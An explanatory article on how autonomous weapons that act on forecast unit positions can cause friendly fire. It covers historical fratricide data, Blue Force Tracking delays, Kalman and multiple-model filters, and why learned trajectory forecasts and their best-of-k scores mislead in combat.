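# Autonomous weapons that act on predicted positions, and the risk of attacking friendly forces

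## What predicted positions are and how weapons use them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. An autonomous weapon can cause fratricide if it relies on a wrong estimate of where friendly and enemy units are, or will be when it arrives. Such estimates are hard to avoid because no sensor detects every unit at the moment of attack.

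In a hypothetical case, a friendly armoured platoon reports its position on a road at 10:00 and says it is heading north at 10 kilometres an hour. Planners expect it to have covered 5 kilometres by 10:30. They launch a loitering weapon, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. They set it to attack any armoured vehicle more than 6 kilometres up the road from that position, starting at 10:30, because they believe only enemy vehicles are there. But the road is clear, so the platoon drives at 16 kilometres an hour and is 8 kilometres along by 10:30. The weapon's camera correctly recognises armoured vehicles, and the weapon attacks them. The weapon has worked as designed, but it has attacked friendly forces because the planners' estimate of the platoon's speed was wrong.

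### Measured, estimated and forecast positions

A measured position is where a sensor or a navigation receiver located a unit at a stated time, such as the platoon's location at 10:00. A position report is the message that carries it. By 10:20 this report is 20 minutes old (its data age), and a map that still shows the platoon at its 10:00 location is wrong by more than 5 kilometres. A computer can reduce the error by assuming the platoon has kept moving at its reported speed, which puts it 3.3 kilometres up the road. This is an estimate of the present position, while the planners' figure of 5 kilometres at 10:30 is a forecast of a future position.

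Both calculated figures are strictly forecasts, because each is an estimate for a time later than the last observation. At 10:20 someone can radio the platoon and learn that the estimate of its present position is 2 kilometres short, but nobody can yet observe where it will be at 10:30. A weapon that takes ten minutes to arrive needs the estimate of the future position, even if its operators' screen shows the estimate of the present one.

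Computers usually store such estimates as tracks. A track is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity, built from successive observations. Software can keep a track moving across a display after the observations stop. Unless the display shows how old the data is, an operator may be unable to tell a newly observed position from a calculated one.

Positions matter to a weapon because they help to determine whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral, a process called combat identification. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the U.S. Congress, describes this process in its chapter *Avoiding Fratricide*. Soldiers combine general knowledge of where friendly and enemy units are supposed to be with specific evidence about the object in view, such as its shape or its reply to a coded radio signal. Soldiers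 then follow rules of engagement on what to assume when the evidence is ambiguous.

Expected movement is part of the general knowledge. A unit that approaches from the rear looks friendly, and one that comes out of enemy territory looks hostile. If every friendly unit has orders to advance north, soldiers will probably mistake a unit that crosses their front from the side for an enemy. *Avoiding Fratricide* also cites a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide vanished when the modellers gave the forces either perfect knowledge of the tactical situation or perfect identification equipment. Either can replace the other in principle, because anyone who knows exactly where all friendly forces are can treat anyone else as an enemy, although this reasoning leaves out civilians. The planners in the hypothetical case reasoned in the same way, but they relied on a forecast instead of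 exact knowledge.

Something very similar nearly happened in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. A group of U.S. tanks had halted to let a second unit catch up, and radio messages confirmed that the whole second unit was behind them. Two Iraqi tanks crossed in front of them, and the Americans destroyed both. Minutes later, two more armoured vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. Everything the crews knew about the situation suggested that these were Iraqi too, but one gunner saw on his thermal sight that they had the hot wheels of U.S. infantry fighting vehicles, and he called out to hold fire. They were the second unit's scouts, who were ahead of the tanks and heading west, although the reports had placed them behind the tanks and heading north. In the hypothetical case, only the weapon's software could catch such an error, and it would have to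 distinguish U.S. vehicles from Iraqi ones, not just vehicles from rocks.

### How common fratricide is

The best-known friendly-fire figures come from the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 U.S. combat deaths (24 percent) and 72 of the 467 nonfatal casualties (15 percent). The Office of Technology Assessment gave four explanations for the high share. Total U.S. losses were very low, so a few dozen deaths made up a large fraction of them. The war was too short for troops to learn from experience and bring the rate down. U.S. forces were so dominant that they fired most of the rounds. And U.S. tank shells contained depleted uranium, which leaves a detectable trace on whatever it strikes, so investigators could prove cases that would once have been attributed to enemy fire.

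The last of these suggests instead that the Gulf figure seemed high partly because the older figures were too low. Military writers had long used 2 percent of casualties as a rule of thumb, but the agency found a much higher rate in every case with good data. Army doctors who autopsied soldiers killed on Bougainville, in the South Pacific, in 1944 attributed 22 of 91 deaths to friendly fire, again 24 percent. In a survey of casualties in Vietnam between 1967 and 1969, 10 percent of the deaths were from four types of weapon that almost certainly only U.S. and allied troops had, which makes 10 percent a minimum for friendly fire. These surveys cover particular units in particular campaigns, so they can't be used to calculate a general rate.

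The rate of friendly fire also depends on what the deaths are compared with. The 35 American deaths from friendly fire in the Gulf War equal well under 1 percent of the 20,000 or more enemy dead. The agency thought this comparison was better for a war between equals, where relative losses help decide who wins, and that friendly fire's share of one's own casualties was the better measure for a war whose outcome is hardly in doubt. Neither measure gives a rate that could be applied to an autonomous weapon, because nearly all of the agency's historical cases involved a deliberate, mistaken decision by a person.

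Definitions of friendly fire also differ. The broadest include anyone hurt by a weapon from their own side, unless it was their own weapon. The U.S. Army's training command used a much narrower definition, which covered only firing on friendly forces in the belief that they were the enemy. The agency excluded only purely mechanical malfunctions. The Army's definition fits autonomous weapons badly, because no person needs to hold a mistaken belief about the target at the moment of attack. The agency's definition fits the hypothetical platoon better, because the platoon's own side sent the weapon and nothing malfunctioned.

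In the cases studied closely, much of the problem was that shooters did not know where friendly forces were. The U.S. Army sorted 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam by cause and attributed 45 percent to poor coordination and 26 percent to misidentification. A RAND study summarised by the Office of Technology Assessment looked at 83 mock battles at the Army's National Training Center, where lasers stand in for bullets and a recording system logs who shot whom. It found 18 cases of fratricide. Half could have been avoided if the shooter had known where a neighbouring friendly unit was, and another third if he had known where single isolated vehicles were. Only the remaining sixth, in which friend and enemy were close together, required a device to tell them apart. The sample is small and the battles were not real, but the findings explain why an army would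 want better information about positions, and why it might want to fill the gaps with predicted ones.

### Predictive battlespace awareness

In the early 2000s, U.S. military planners called one kind of forecasting "predictive battlespace awareness". The United States Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Predictive Battlespace Awareness to Improve Military Effectiveness* (2002) included a panel report on tools for prediction and confirmation. The U.S. Air Force doctrine document *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Operations* (2007) defined the term as an understanding of the battlespace "in time, space, and effect". The core of this awareness was the ability to combine patterns of enemy activity to predict the enemy's intent or possible courses of action.

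The doctrine divided the work into five parts that run in parallel. Analysts study the terrain and the enemy's capabilities to work out what the enemy could do (intelligence preparation), and they develop targets. Planners decide where to point the sensors, crews operate them, and staffs assess the results. Ben Ames, a trade journalist who described the Air Force's preparations for a 2004 experiment, listed every part except assessment, so the scheme was evidently still changing.

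A predicted course of action is much less precise than a predicted position. "The enemy will probably withdraw behind the river tonight" predicts a course of action, while "Six vehicles will be at this bridge at 02:20" predicts a position and could be used to aim a weapon. The main purpose of predictions in the doctrine was to show commanders where to point their sensors and when to expect a decision. People used the sensors to look at the predicted area, then decided whether to attack. The doctrine hardly covers friendly platoons that get ahead of schedule.

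The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, invited bids for a new programme in *Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID)* (2004), which described predicting enemy actions as largely manual and mental work. Staffs seldom ran computer wargames in the field, and when they did, either people controlled the simulated enemy or it followed simple reactive rules. DARPA wanted an "automated enemy predictor" that would give a continuously updated picture of probable enemy actions in ground combat. It planned three twelve-month phases, the first to produce software that could reason through moves and countermoves, the second to produce software that could recognise deception, and the third to produce a product that could connect to existing command systems. The predictions were intended for commanders and their staffs, and the announcement contains no plan for a weapon to act on them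 by itself.

### Autonomous weapons in use by late 2026

The autonomy that Russia and Ukraine use most covers only the last seconds of an attack. Usually an operator finds and designates a target, and software then takes over so that the drone holds its aim after jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. The fullest account of it is the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation. Because a person picks the target, these drones fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with such guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In its tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.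 Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame wrote in Salon that drones with autonomous functions appear to be a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed, and that no reliable count exists.

A few models reportedly select their own targets after launch. Russia reportedly fielded one attack drone, the V2U, in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who took apart recovered V2Us found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software, and variants from late 2025 no longer carried the communications equipment that would point to an operator. According to McAuliffe, the V2U can use computer vision to recognise, follow and select among objects after launch. Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that his forces had struck in Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot. Ukraine has not mass-produced that drone.

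An earlier Ukrainian attack, near Bakhmut in about 2024, resembles the hypothetical case more closely. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that flew into a field and killed at least two Russian soldiers. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If that is accurate, the safety of Ukrainian troops depended on the belief that none of them was in the area or would enter it before the drones finished. The Salon article casts some doubt on whether the drones were autonomous, since other reports describe them as preprogrammed.

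The best-documented case is the strike on Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. About six small fixed-wing drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. They had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators found consumer-grade Nvidia computers in two of them. The computers were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images the drones used for navigation and the code that specified what to attack. One drone's software most likely selected the station's propane tanks as its target. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them.

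Accounts differ on how much the Russian operators had decided. According to the Hindustan Times, they chose only the area, and the drone's software had to search it for a kind of object it could recognise. According to Salon, the operators selected the petrol station and the software chose only the final aim point, which McAuliffe calls a less comprehensive form of autonomy. The accounts differ mostly over whether the petrol station was the target or the place where the software looked for one. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts a weapon as autonomous if its user does not choose, or even know, the specific target and the precise time and location of the strike. The drone probably meets that test. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons has nearly the same wording as the committee's basic definition.

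All these reports describe image recognition. The software compares what a camera sees with categories that its developers trained it on, or with stored pictures of the ground. Propane tanks do not move, so the Zaporizhzhia drone did not need a movement forecast. A drone that chases a vehicle must anticipate its motion, but only seconds ahead and with the vehicle in view, so each new image can correct the last guess. None of the reports mentions a weapon that received predicted positions of units out of its sight. Image recognition also has weaknesses. In *Known Unknowns*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2021) argued that problems with data will cause some unforeseeable failures in autonomous systems. The argument would extend to a feed of position reports, though this is an inference, not evidence about any weapon now flying.

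The people killed in these accounts are enemy soldiers and civilians. None of the accounts describes an autonomous weapon hitting its own side for any reason, including a movement forecast. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the writers were concerned with human control and the law, not friendly fire, and a drone without a radio link leaves little behind but wreckage. Armies are also slow to publish such mistakes. The Office of Technology Assessment considered the historical record of fratricide particularly suspect because full disclosure can end careers. Air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, 2024 and 2026. These incidents are better recorded, but they involved bad information about aircraft, not weapons that forecast the movement of ground units.

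On 2 February 1991, a U.S. aircraft fired a HARM, a missile that homes on radar signals, at an Iraqi radar. The missile lost the signal, searched for it again and locked on to a nearby American radar, wounding two soldiers. It did not predict anyone's position and had no information about which radars were American.

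## How old position reports are carried forward to the present

U.S. Army and Marine Corps vehicles report their positions automatically through Blue Force Tracking, a satellite network named after the colour that marks friendly forces on military maps. According to *Keeping the force coordinated and ready to act*, a page by Viasat, which supplies the equipment, U.S. forces use the current version on more than 100,000 vehicles and other platforms. The system's designers meant it for soldiers looking at a screen. It shows how old and incomplete friendly position data can be, even in a very well-funded army.

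### From a satellite receiver to a map

A satellite navigation receiver calculates a vehicle's position, and an onboard computer puts the position and speed into a report. In the first version of the network, the report went up to a satellite, down to a ground station and on to an operations centre in the United States, which sorted the traffic and broadcast it back to the units. *Army to upgrade force-tracking system* (Osborn, 2010) describes this route, based on information from the network's product manager, Bryan Stephens. The equipment could not send and receive at the same time, so a position could take minutes to pass between two vehicles on the same road.

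Stephens expected the second generation to cut this to seconds, because the ground station would return messages directly to the units. But the American centre remained. *Joint Battle Command* (2015), a report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, found that the network still could not function without central routing when new software for it was tested in 2014. The receiving vehicle's computer merges the incoming reports with those it already holds and draws each unit as an icon.

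Published delays range from seconds to minutes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers saw their own positions update within 10 to 15 seconds, but those of other friendly units took several minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004). In Defense One's *Blue Force Tracking system’s next gen comes closer to real time* (2008), Al Abejon, who was in charge of the aviation version, admitted that it did not meet the stated requirement but thought it had been good enough. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012) reports that the old delay was up to five minutes and that a 2011 software update cut it to ten seconds or less. SatNews (2009) gave the second-generation network's refresh rate as up to once every two seconds.

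Those last figures come from the trade press, but the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found more problems. In a 2011 test, it saw icons freeze for 30 seconds to 5 minutes. In late 2014, soldiers on road marches found icons trailing 30 minutes to an hour behind the vehicles. A patch that adjusted the load on the computer's processor cut the lag to two or three minutes, which suggests that much of the delay arose inside the vehicles rather than in space. DOT&E reported that the Army had corrected the fault by June 2015. The table shows how far a column driving at 20 kilometres an hour would travel during each delay.

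| Case | Delay or interval | Distance at 20 km/h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, before the 2011 update | up to 5 minutes | up to 1.7 km | StrategyPage |
| After the 2011 update | 10 seconds or less | up to 56 m | StrategyPage |
| Second generation, fastest refresh | 2 seconds | 11 m | SatNews |
| Frozen icons, 2011 test | 30 seconds to 5 minutes | 170 m to 1.7 km | DOT&E |
| Requirement for moving vehicles, 2014 test | 8 seconds | 44 m | DOT&E |
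| Lagging icons, late 2014 | 30 to 60 minutes | 10 to 20 km | DOT&E |

A map can redraw every two seconds with positions that are minutes old, so the eight-second requirement for report delivery is a better guide to data age than the refresh interval. In the main 2014 test, 87 percent of reports between moving vehicles less than 5 kilometres apart arrived within eight seconds, against a requirement of 75 percent. Beyond 10 kilometres, where the Army had set no requirement, only 65 percent arrived in that time. The limit for stationary command posts was 20 minutes, a delay that does no harm unless the command post moves.

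The network met its requirements for timeliness, yet the map was often wrong. Of some 247,000 messages from command posts, 2.3 percent showed the post moving, some at up to 200 kilometres an hour. These reports could not be true, because crews switch off the equipment and pack it away before they move a command post. Soldiers also saw "ghost" icons in places where the unit was not. They recognised most of these because they could see the real vehicle nearby, so they may well have missed ghosts of units out of sight. When soldiers doubted an icon, they called the unit by radio or chat, which a weapon without a radio link cannot do.

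DOT&E rated the software "not operationally effective", but an expert panel judged that it had improved awareness and reduced fratricide during the exercise. Both assessments can be right, because people can get a lot of use out of a map they know is unreliable.

### Units missing from the map

An area that looks empty on the map may hold friendly troops who are not reporting. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that U.S. forces in Iraq in 2003 used as many as nine tracking systems, which often could not exchange data. One Marine network depended on line-of-sight relay towers, and fast-moving troops often outran them. The Army's system was thinly distributed because there had been too little time to build more sets and too little satellite capacity. In 2005 its satellite and radio versions still could not work together and had different security classifications, according to DOT&E's *Force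 XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below (FBCB2)/ Blue Force Tracking (BFT)*. Allied troops on a separate national network would be missing from the map for the same reasons.

Units that have the equipment can also stop reporting. A command post that packs its set away goes silent just as its last reported position becomes wrong. In the 2014 tests, a computer took eight minutes on average to restart, and encryption devices lost their keys, which put a set out of action until a specialist could help. An enemy can jam the satellite navigation signal, the message or both. The U.S. Army's *Army set to modernize Blue Force Tracking network* reports that engineers planning the next network studied how to give soldiers reliable positions without GPS. Troops on foot appear only if they carry their own connected device. When infantry climb out of a vehicle, the icon stays with the vehicle.

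The absence of a friendly icon on a map is stronger evidence that no friendly unit is there when a larger share of friendly units appear on the map. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a friendly vehicle is in an area before anyone consults the map. If 90 percent of friendly vehicles appear on the map, an empty map lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If only half appear, it lowers the chance to 11 percent. If the only friendly vehicles that could be there belong to an ally on another network, the chance stays at 20 percent, because the map would be empty whether or not they were there.

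In June 2014, a U.S. bomber killed five American troops in an air strike in Afghanistan, according to Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*. The pilot had looked for the infrared strobe lights that U.S. troops wore and reported seeing none, which was taken as confirmation of where the troops were. But the B-1B was flying a five-mile orbit, outside the range of the crew's night-vision goggles (The Washington Times, 2014), so the crew would have seen no strobes wherever the troops were.

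On 23 March 2003, a lack of reports misled a Marine air controller on the ground at Nasiriyah, in southern Iraq. Marine units around the city had lost communication, and commanders became confused about where American troops were, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle*. The controller believed that his unit was the farthest north, and he cleared A-10 attack aircraft to strike ahead of it. They hit a Marine company and may have killed as many as ten Marines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Friendly fire still deadly in today's wars* describes another attack in Iraq, in which American pilots asked twice about friendly forces. Ground controllers told them that they were "well clear of friendlies", and the attack killed a British soldier.

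AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, reported after the early operations in Afghanistan and Iraq that no unit with Blue Force Tracking was known to have been in a friendly-fire incident. This is encouraging, but few units had the system. The same article warned that Blue Force Tracking could not replace IFF, in which friendly transponders reply to a coded radio signal, because the tracking data was not shared in real time. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that even with IFF, most shooters would hesitate to fire just because a target had not replied, so a target that doesn't reply is in effect treated as unknown.

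### The Kandahar bombing

On 5 December 2001, a U.S. bomber attacked friendly forces near Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, using a coordinate that was recent and accurate. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, relies on unnamed defence officials for its explanation of the cause and was published before the military finished its investigation.

An Air Force controller was with American special forces and Afghan fighters in the village of Showali Kowt. He calculated the position of Taliban fighters across the river, then changed the batteries in his GPS unit, which caused it to display its own location. He did not re-enter the target's coordinates, and he radioed the displayed ones to a B-52. The bomber dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb, which landed among the Americans and their allies. It killed three U.S. soldiers, and flying glass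 cut Hamid Karzai, who was named Afghanistan's interim leader later that day. The *Defense Department Report, December 5* put the number of Afghan dead at five, while local commanders and Karzai's brother put it at about 25.

Time later gave the same explanation, except that in its version the GPS unit itself sent the coordinate to the aircraft. In both versions, the receiver measured a position correctly and the bomb went where it was sent, but the position was a friendly one that everyone took for the enemy's. A more precise receiver or a faster network would not have prevented this mistake. Software could have caught it by comparing the target with the controller's own position, but only if it had received that position separately and correctly labelled.

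### Distance, speed and data age

Multiplying speed by data age, as in the platoon's case, gives a single estimate of how far a unit has moved, without showing how reliable that estimate is. A column that was driving at 20 kilometres an hour when it reported its position 10 minutes ago may now be 3.3 kilometres further on, or it may have stopped a minute after the report.

The result is only as accurate as the reported speed and time. If software used the speed in one of the false 200-kilometre-an-hour messages, after ten minutes it would place a parked command post 33 kilometres away. Wrong times cause similar errors. During the 2014 test, about 10 percent of the records that the network produced when units changed their chain of command had inaccurate or inconsistent "as of" times. DOT&E found that this hardly affected the exercise, but extrapolating from a record requires knowing when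 it was true.

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, improves on the multiplication by calculating an uncertainty along with the position. It alternates between a predict step, which moves the estimate forward in time and increases the uncertainty, and an update step, which combines the prediction with a new measurement and reduces the uncertainty. Many tracking systems use some version of it.

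For motion along one axis, such as a straight road, the predicted position after t seconds is

p(t) = p + vt

where p is the last estimated position and v the last estimated speed. The uncertainty in that prediction grows as

σ²(t) = σp² + σv²t² + qt³/3

Here σ(t), the forecast's stated spread, is the standard deviation of the predicted position in metres. The errors in the starting position and speed have standard deviations σp and σv, and the formula assumes that these errors are unrelated. The symbol q stands for the strength of the small random accelerations that the designer expects, as when drivers slow down for a bend or close up on the vehicle in front. With no other information, these accelerations add √(qt) to the uncertainty in speed after t seconds.

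This example uses illustrative values, not measurements of any army's vehicles. The starting position is accurate to 10 metres (σp = 10 m), the speed is accurate to 1 metre per second (σv = 1 m/s), and q = 0.01 m²/s³. After one minute, the three terms are 100, 3,600 and 720 square metres. They add up to 4,420 square metres, and the spread is the square root of that, about 66 metres. After ten minutes, the terms are 100, 360,000 and 720,000 square metres, and the spread is about 1,040 metres.

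By then the receiver's original error makes up less than a hundredth of one percent of the total, so a better receiver would make almost no difference, but fresher data would help a great deal. According to Osborn, the Army required an icon to be within 200 metres of the vehicle. With these values, the spread passes 200 metres in less than three minutes. If the spread is the same in both directions and the errors follow a bell curve, a circle with a 90 percent chance of containing the column after ten minutes has a radius of 2.2 kilometres and covers more than 15 square kilometres.

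The formula can also be used to check the planners' margin in the hypothetical case, which was one kilometre beyond the 5 kilometres they expected the platoon to cover. With the same values, the spread after 30 minutes is 4.8 kilometres, about five times their margin, which leaves a 42 percent chance that the platoon was already in the attack area. The same calculation gives a 15 percent chance that the platoon was south of its starting point. That is implausible for a platoon ordered north, and suggests that the formula is being used beyond the range where it is reliable.

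### Correcting the track with a new report

Suppose the column's next report arrives after one minute. The filter predicted that the column would be 333 metres further on, with a spread of 66 metres, but the new measurement puts it at 250 metres, with an error of about 10 metres. The update step calculates a weight, called the gain:

K = σ²(t) / (σ²(t) + r²)

The symbol r is the standard deviation of the new measurement's error. The gain here is 4,420 divided by 4,520, or 0.98, so the filter moves its estimate 98 percent of the way from the prediction to the measurement and puts the column at 252 metres. In symbols, with z for the measured position:

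new position = p(t) + K(z − p(t))

new variance = (1 − K)σ²(t)

The spread falls to just under 10 metres. The filter also lowers the estimated speed from 20 to about 15 kilometres an hour, because a column that has fallen short of its predicted position has probably been driving more slowly than it reported.

Carrying a position report forward works only if the software has the time of each measurement. If it treats a five-minute-old report as current, it moves the track back towards where the column was five minutes ago and gives a spread of about 10 metres, even though the column may be 1.7 kilometres away.

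The formulas for the spread depend only on elapsed time and the error sizes that the designer chose, not on the measured position z. The basic filter therefore computes the same spread however accurate its predictions have been. Designers can add a check that raises an alarm when new reports keep landing far from the predictions, but the check cannot work when no new reports arrive, which is when extrapolation matters most.

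### Halts, turns and roads

The growth formula describes a vehicle that drives on at roughly the same speed, with small random changes. Columns often do something else. In the 2014 test, 85 percent of the messages from vehicles reported a speed of zero. (The share of time spent at a halt may differ, since vehicles need not report at the same rate when they stop.)

If the column in the example halts just after its report, it is 3.3 kilometres short of the ten-minute prediction. This error is more than three times the stated spread of 1,040 metres, which under a bell curve has a chance of about 1 in 750. Columns halt for ten minutes far more often than that. If the column turns right at a junction and keeps its speed, the prediction is wrong by 4.7 kilometres. A larger q would cover halts, but it would also often make the region too wide to be useful for planning an attack.

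The formula spreads the uncertainty evenly over fields, rivers and hillsides, but a truck column is probably on a road. A map can narrow the estimate to the roads, but the estimate will then be wrong if the column has left them. At a junction, the possible positions split into separate branches, and the midpoint between two branches may be somewhere trucks can't go, such as a lake.

Errors within a column are also correlated. When the lead vehicle stops, the vehicles behind it stop too, so old reports from ten vehicles in one column are not ten independent checks. Averaging them reduces the receivers' errors but not the error from assuming that the column kept moving.

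### When software confuses two units

Blue Force Tracking messages identify the unit that sent them, but radar detections usually do not identify the unit detected. Militaries want to combine the two kinds of data. In 2004 the Army's project manager for Blue Force Tracking told Air & Space Forces Magazine that radar aircraft tracking enemy ground forces would share data with the network.

Software then has to decide whether a radar detection belongs to an existing track, which is called association. A common method is to draw a region around each predicted position, scaled to the stated spread, and accept any detection that falls inside it. The region is small soon after a report. After ten minutes without one, a region of three standard deviations in the example extends 3.1 kilometres either way and may contain several other vehicles, some of them hostile.

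Suppose a friendly and an enemy vehicle approach the same crossroads, and radar loses both behind buildings. Two vehicles come out on the other side. If the software matches them to the wrong tracks, it labels the friendly vehicle as enemy and the enemy vehicle as friendly. New radar detections then keep both tracks accurate to within metres. The small stated spread correctly describes the uncertainty in position, but it doesn't cover identity. As in the Kandahar mistake, an accurate position is given the wrong meaning, but here the software can make the mistake on its own. The cruiser USS Gettysburg also had problems with faulty tracks before it shot down a U.S. fighter in 2024, a case covered with the other shootdowns.

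Software can also fail to connect two observations of one vehicle. If a friendly truck is driving at 20 kilometres an hour, a position report that is two minutes old puts it about 670 metres behind where radar now detects it. Without extrapolation, the software may show two vehicles, a friendly one at the old position and an unknown one at the true position. Anyone who treats unknown vehicles in that area as hostile will attack the truck. Extrapolating the report to the time of the radar detection reduces this risk, and can do so even when the forecast is inaccurate.

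### Using several motion models at once

Engineers deal with halts and turns by running several filters side by side. One predicts where the column will be if it drives straight on, another if it has stopped, and a third if it is turning. When a new report arrives, the software gives more weight to the filter whose prediction came closest, allowing for the uncertainty in each prediction. A widely used version, the interacting multiple model filter, also includes set probabilities that a vehicle will switch from one kind of motion to another. It usually reacts to a turn much faster than a single filter, as long as reports keep coming.

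During a silence the software receives no new reports, so the weights change only according to the switching probabilities that the designer chose. If the designer assumes that a moving column has a 5 percent chance of halting in any minute and does not start again, then after ten minutes the software will give a 40 percent chance that the column has halted. That figure might suit a supply convoy on a good road but be badly wrong for a platoon under fire. Learned forecasts are meant to replace such guesses with patterns from recorded movements. The software is also limited to the motions its filters cover, and none of the three above covers a column that turns round and drives back the way it came.

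Even good weights can be lost before the estimate reaches the weapon. Suppose the software gives a 60 percent chance that the column has driven on for 3.3 kilometres and a 40 percent chance that it halted at its reported position. A weapon or display that accepts only one position per unit may receive the average, which is 2 kilometres up the road, where neither filter places the column. If the message includes the spread, it will be about 1.8 kilometres, which is wide enough to show that the position is uncertain. If the message omits the spread, the average can't be distinguished from a measured position.

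## How models forecast where units will move, and why they fail in combat

A designer who runs several motion filters side by side has to guess how often a moving column halts. A learned trajectory model estimates this from recordings of earlier movements, and can adjust the estimate for the road ahead and what nearby vehicles are doing. Another kind of model starts from the enemy's aims and calculates what the enemy would do to achieve them. Both kinds of model can forecast a turn or a halt before a report of it arrives. A basic Kalman filter can't, because it assumes the last known motion continues.

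### Learning from recorded movements

A learned trajectory model typically receives a unit's recent track, a map of the surrounding roads and obstacles, and the tracks of the unit's neighbours. The neighbours' tracks help because vehicles react to each other, as when a truck slows down behind another. The model returns several possible paths, each a list of positions at fixed times, and a probability for each path. For a column approaching a junction, it might give a 50 percent chance of driving straight on, 30 percent of turning right and 20 percent of halting.

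To train the model, developers split each recorded track into an earlier and a later part. The model receives the earlier part and predicts possible paths for the later part. Software measures how far these paths are from the one the vehicle took, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this over many tracks. The model learns from the recordings that trucks slow down before a sharp bend, so developers don't have to write that rule themselves.

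During training, many developers correct only the predicted path that came closest to the one the vehicle took, which leaves the other paths free to cover the other branches of a junction. Correcting every path would pull them all towards the average of the branches, where no vehicle drives. Developers who use this method train the probabilities of the paths separately.

Some models produce a probability distribution instead of a short list of paths. *Virtual Target Trajectory Prediction for Stochastic Targets* (2025) describes one trained on simulated targets, including objects in ballistic flight. It draws 10,000 possible positions in about 0.27 seconds, while the simulation that supplied its training data takes 178 seconds. The forecast distribution matched the simulated one quite well. But a ballistic path depends mostly on gravity and drag, which have very little effect on how a platoon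 moves.

### Average error, final error and the best of several paths

Developers usually score a forecast path with two numbers. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and actual positions over all the time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. With f(t) for the forecast position, a(t) for the actual one and T for the number of steps:

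ADE = (1/T) × the sum of |f(t) − a(t)| for t = 1 to T

FDE = |f(T) − a(T)|

Suppose a model forecasts a column's position at one-minute intervals, assuming it will keep driving at 20 kilometres an hour for ten minutes. The column does so for five minutes and then halts. The forecast is exact until the halt, after which its error grows by 333 metres a minute. The average displacement error (ADE) over the ten positions is 500 metres, but the final displacement error (FDE) is 1.7 kilometres. The FDE is the error that matters for a weapon due to arrive at the tenth minute.

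Both scores measure the error of a single path, but the model has produced several. The usual solution is to calculate the error for each of the k paths and keep only the smallest. The resulting scores, called minADE and minFDE, fall as k rises even if the model gets no better. If a column is equally likely to be anywhere on a 10-kilometre stretch of road, one guess in the middle is wrong by 2.5 kilometres on average. The best of six evenly spaced guesses is wrong by about 420 metres on average, and the best of twenty by 125 metres, although the extra guesses use no new information about where the column is.

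For the column at the junction, a user's error can be much larger than the published score. If the model's probabilities are right and each of its three paths is accurate to 50 metres when the column takes it, the best-of-three error after ten minutes is always 50 metres. The developer can pick the best path because he scores the forecast afterwards, when the column's position is known. A user who acts on the most probable path, straight on, gets that accuracy only half the time. The error is 4.7 kilometres when the column turns right and 3.3 kilometres when it halts, so the user's average error is 2.1 kilometres, about forty times the published score.

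Best-of-k scoring is still useful for self-driving cars, because it measures whether the true path was among the predicted ones, and a car can slow down for all of them. An attack on enemy vehicles usually has to be aimed at one place. To avoid hitting friendly vehicles, however, planners should consider every path with a meaningful probability. A 30 percent chance that a friendly column has turned right is ample reason not to attack the road on the right. But this works only if the model's probabilities are reliable, and minADE and minFDE don't test them.

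Forecast accuracy averaged over many vehicles can also be misleading. In the Army's 2014 test of Blue Force Tracking, most vehicle messages reported a speed of zero. A model that always predicts no movement would do very well on short forecasts from such data, but it would fail for the vehicles that set off, which are the most likely to turn up somewhere unexpected.

### Recent results, mostly from outside combat

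Most public work on learned trajectory models concerns civilian driving, where tests commonly let a model predict six possible paths per vehicle over the next six to eight seconds. A truck at 20 kilometres an hour covers 44 metres in eight seconds. A weapon that takes ten minutes to arrive needs a forecast 75 times as long, and drivers can receive new orders in that time. Low errors on civilian tests are therefore poor evidence that a model can forecast military movements, except perhaps for a drone in the last seconds of a chase.

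In civilian driving, errors can also arise before forecasting begins. According to Cummings (2026), the largest category of self-driving car crashes may come from false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and another vehicle hits it from behind. Self-driving cars are rear-ended in 50 percent of their crashes, compared with about 30 percent for human drivers. Researchers don't know what causes the false detections, but they suspect shadows and low sun. These are perception failures, but a trajectory model that received a false obstacle as a neighbour would forecast traffic moving around it.

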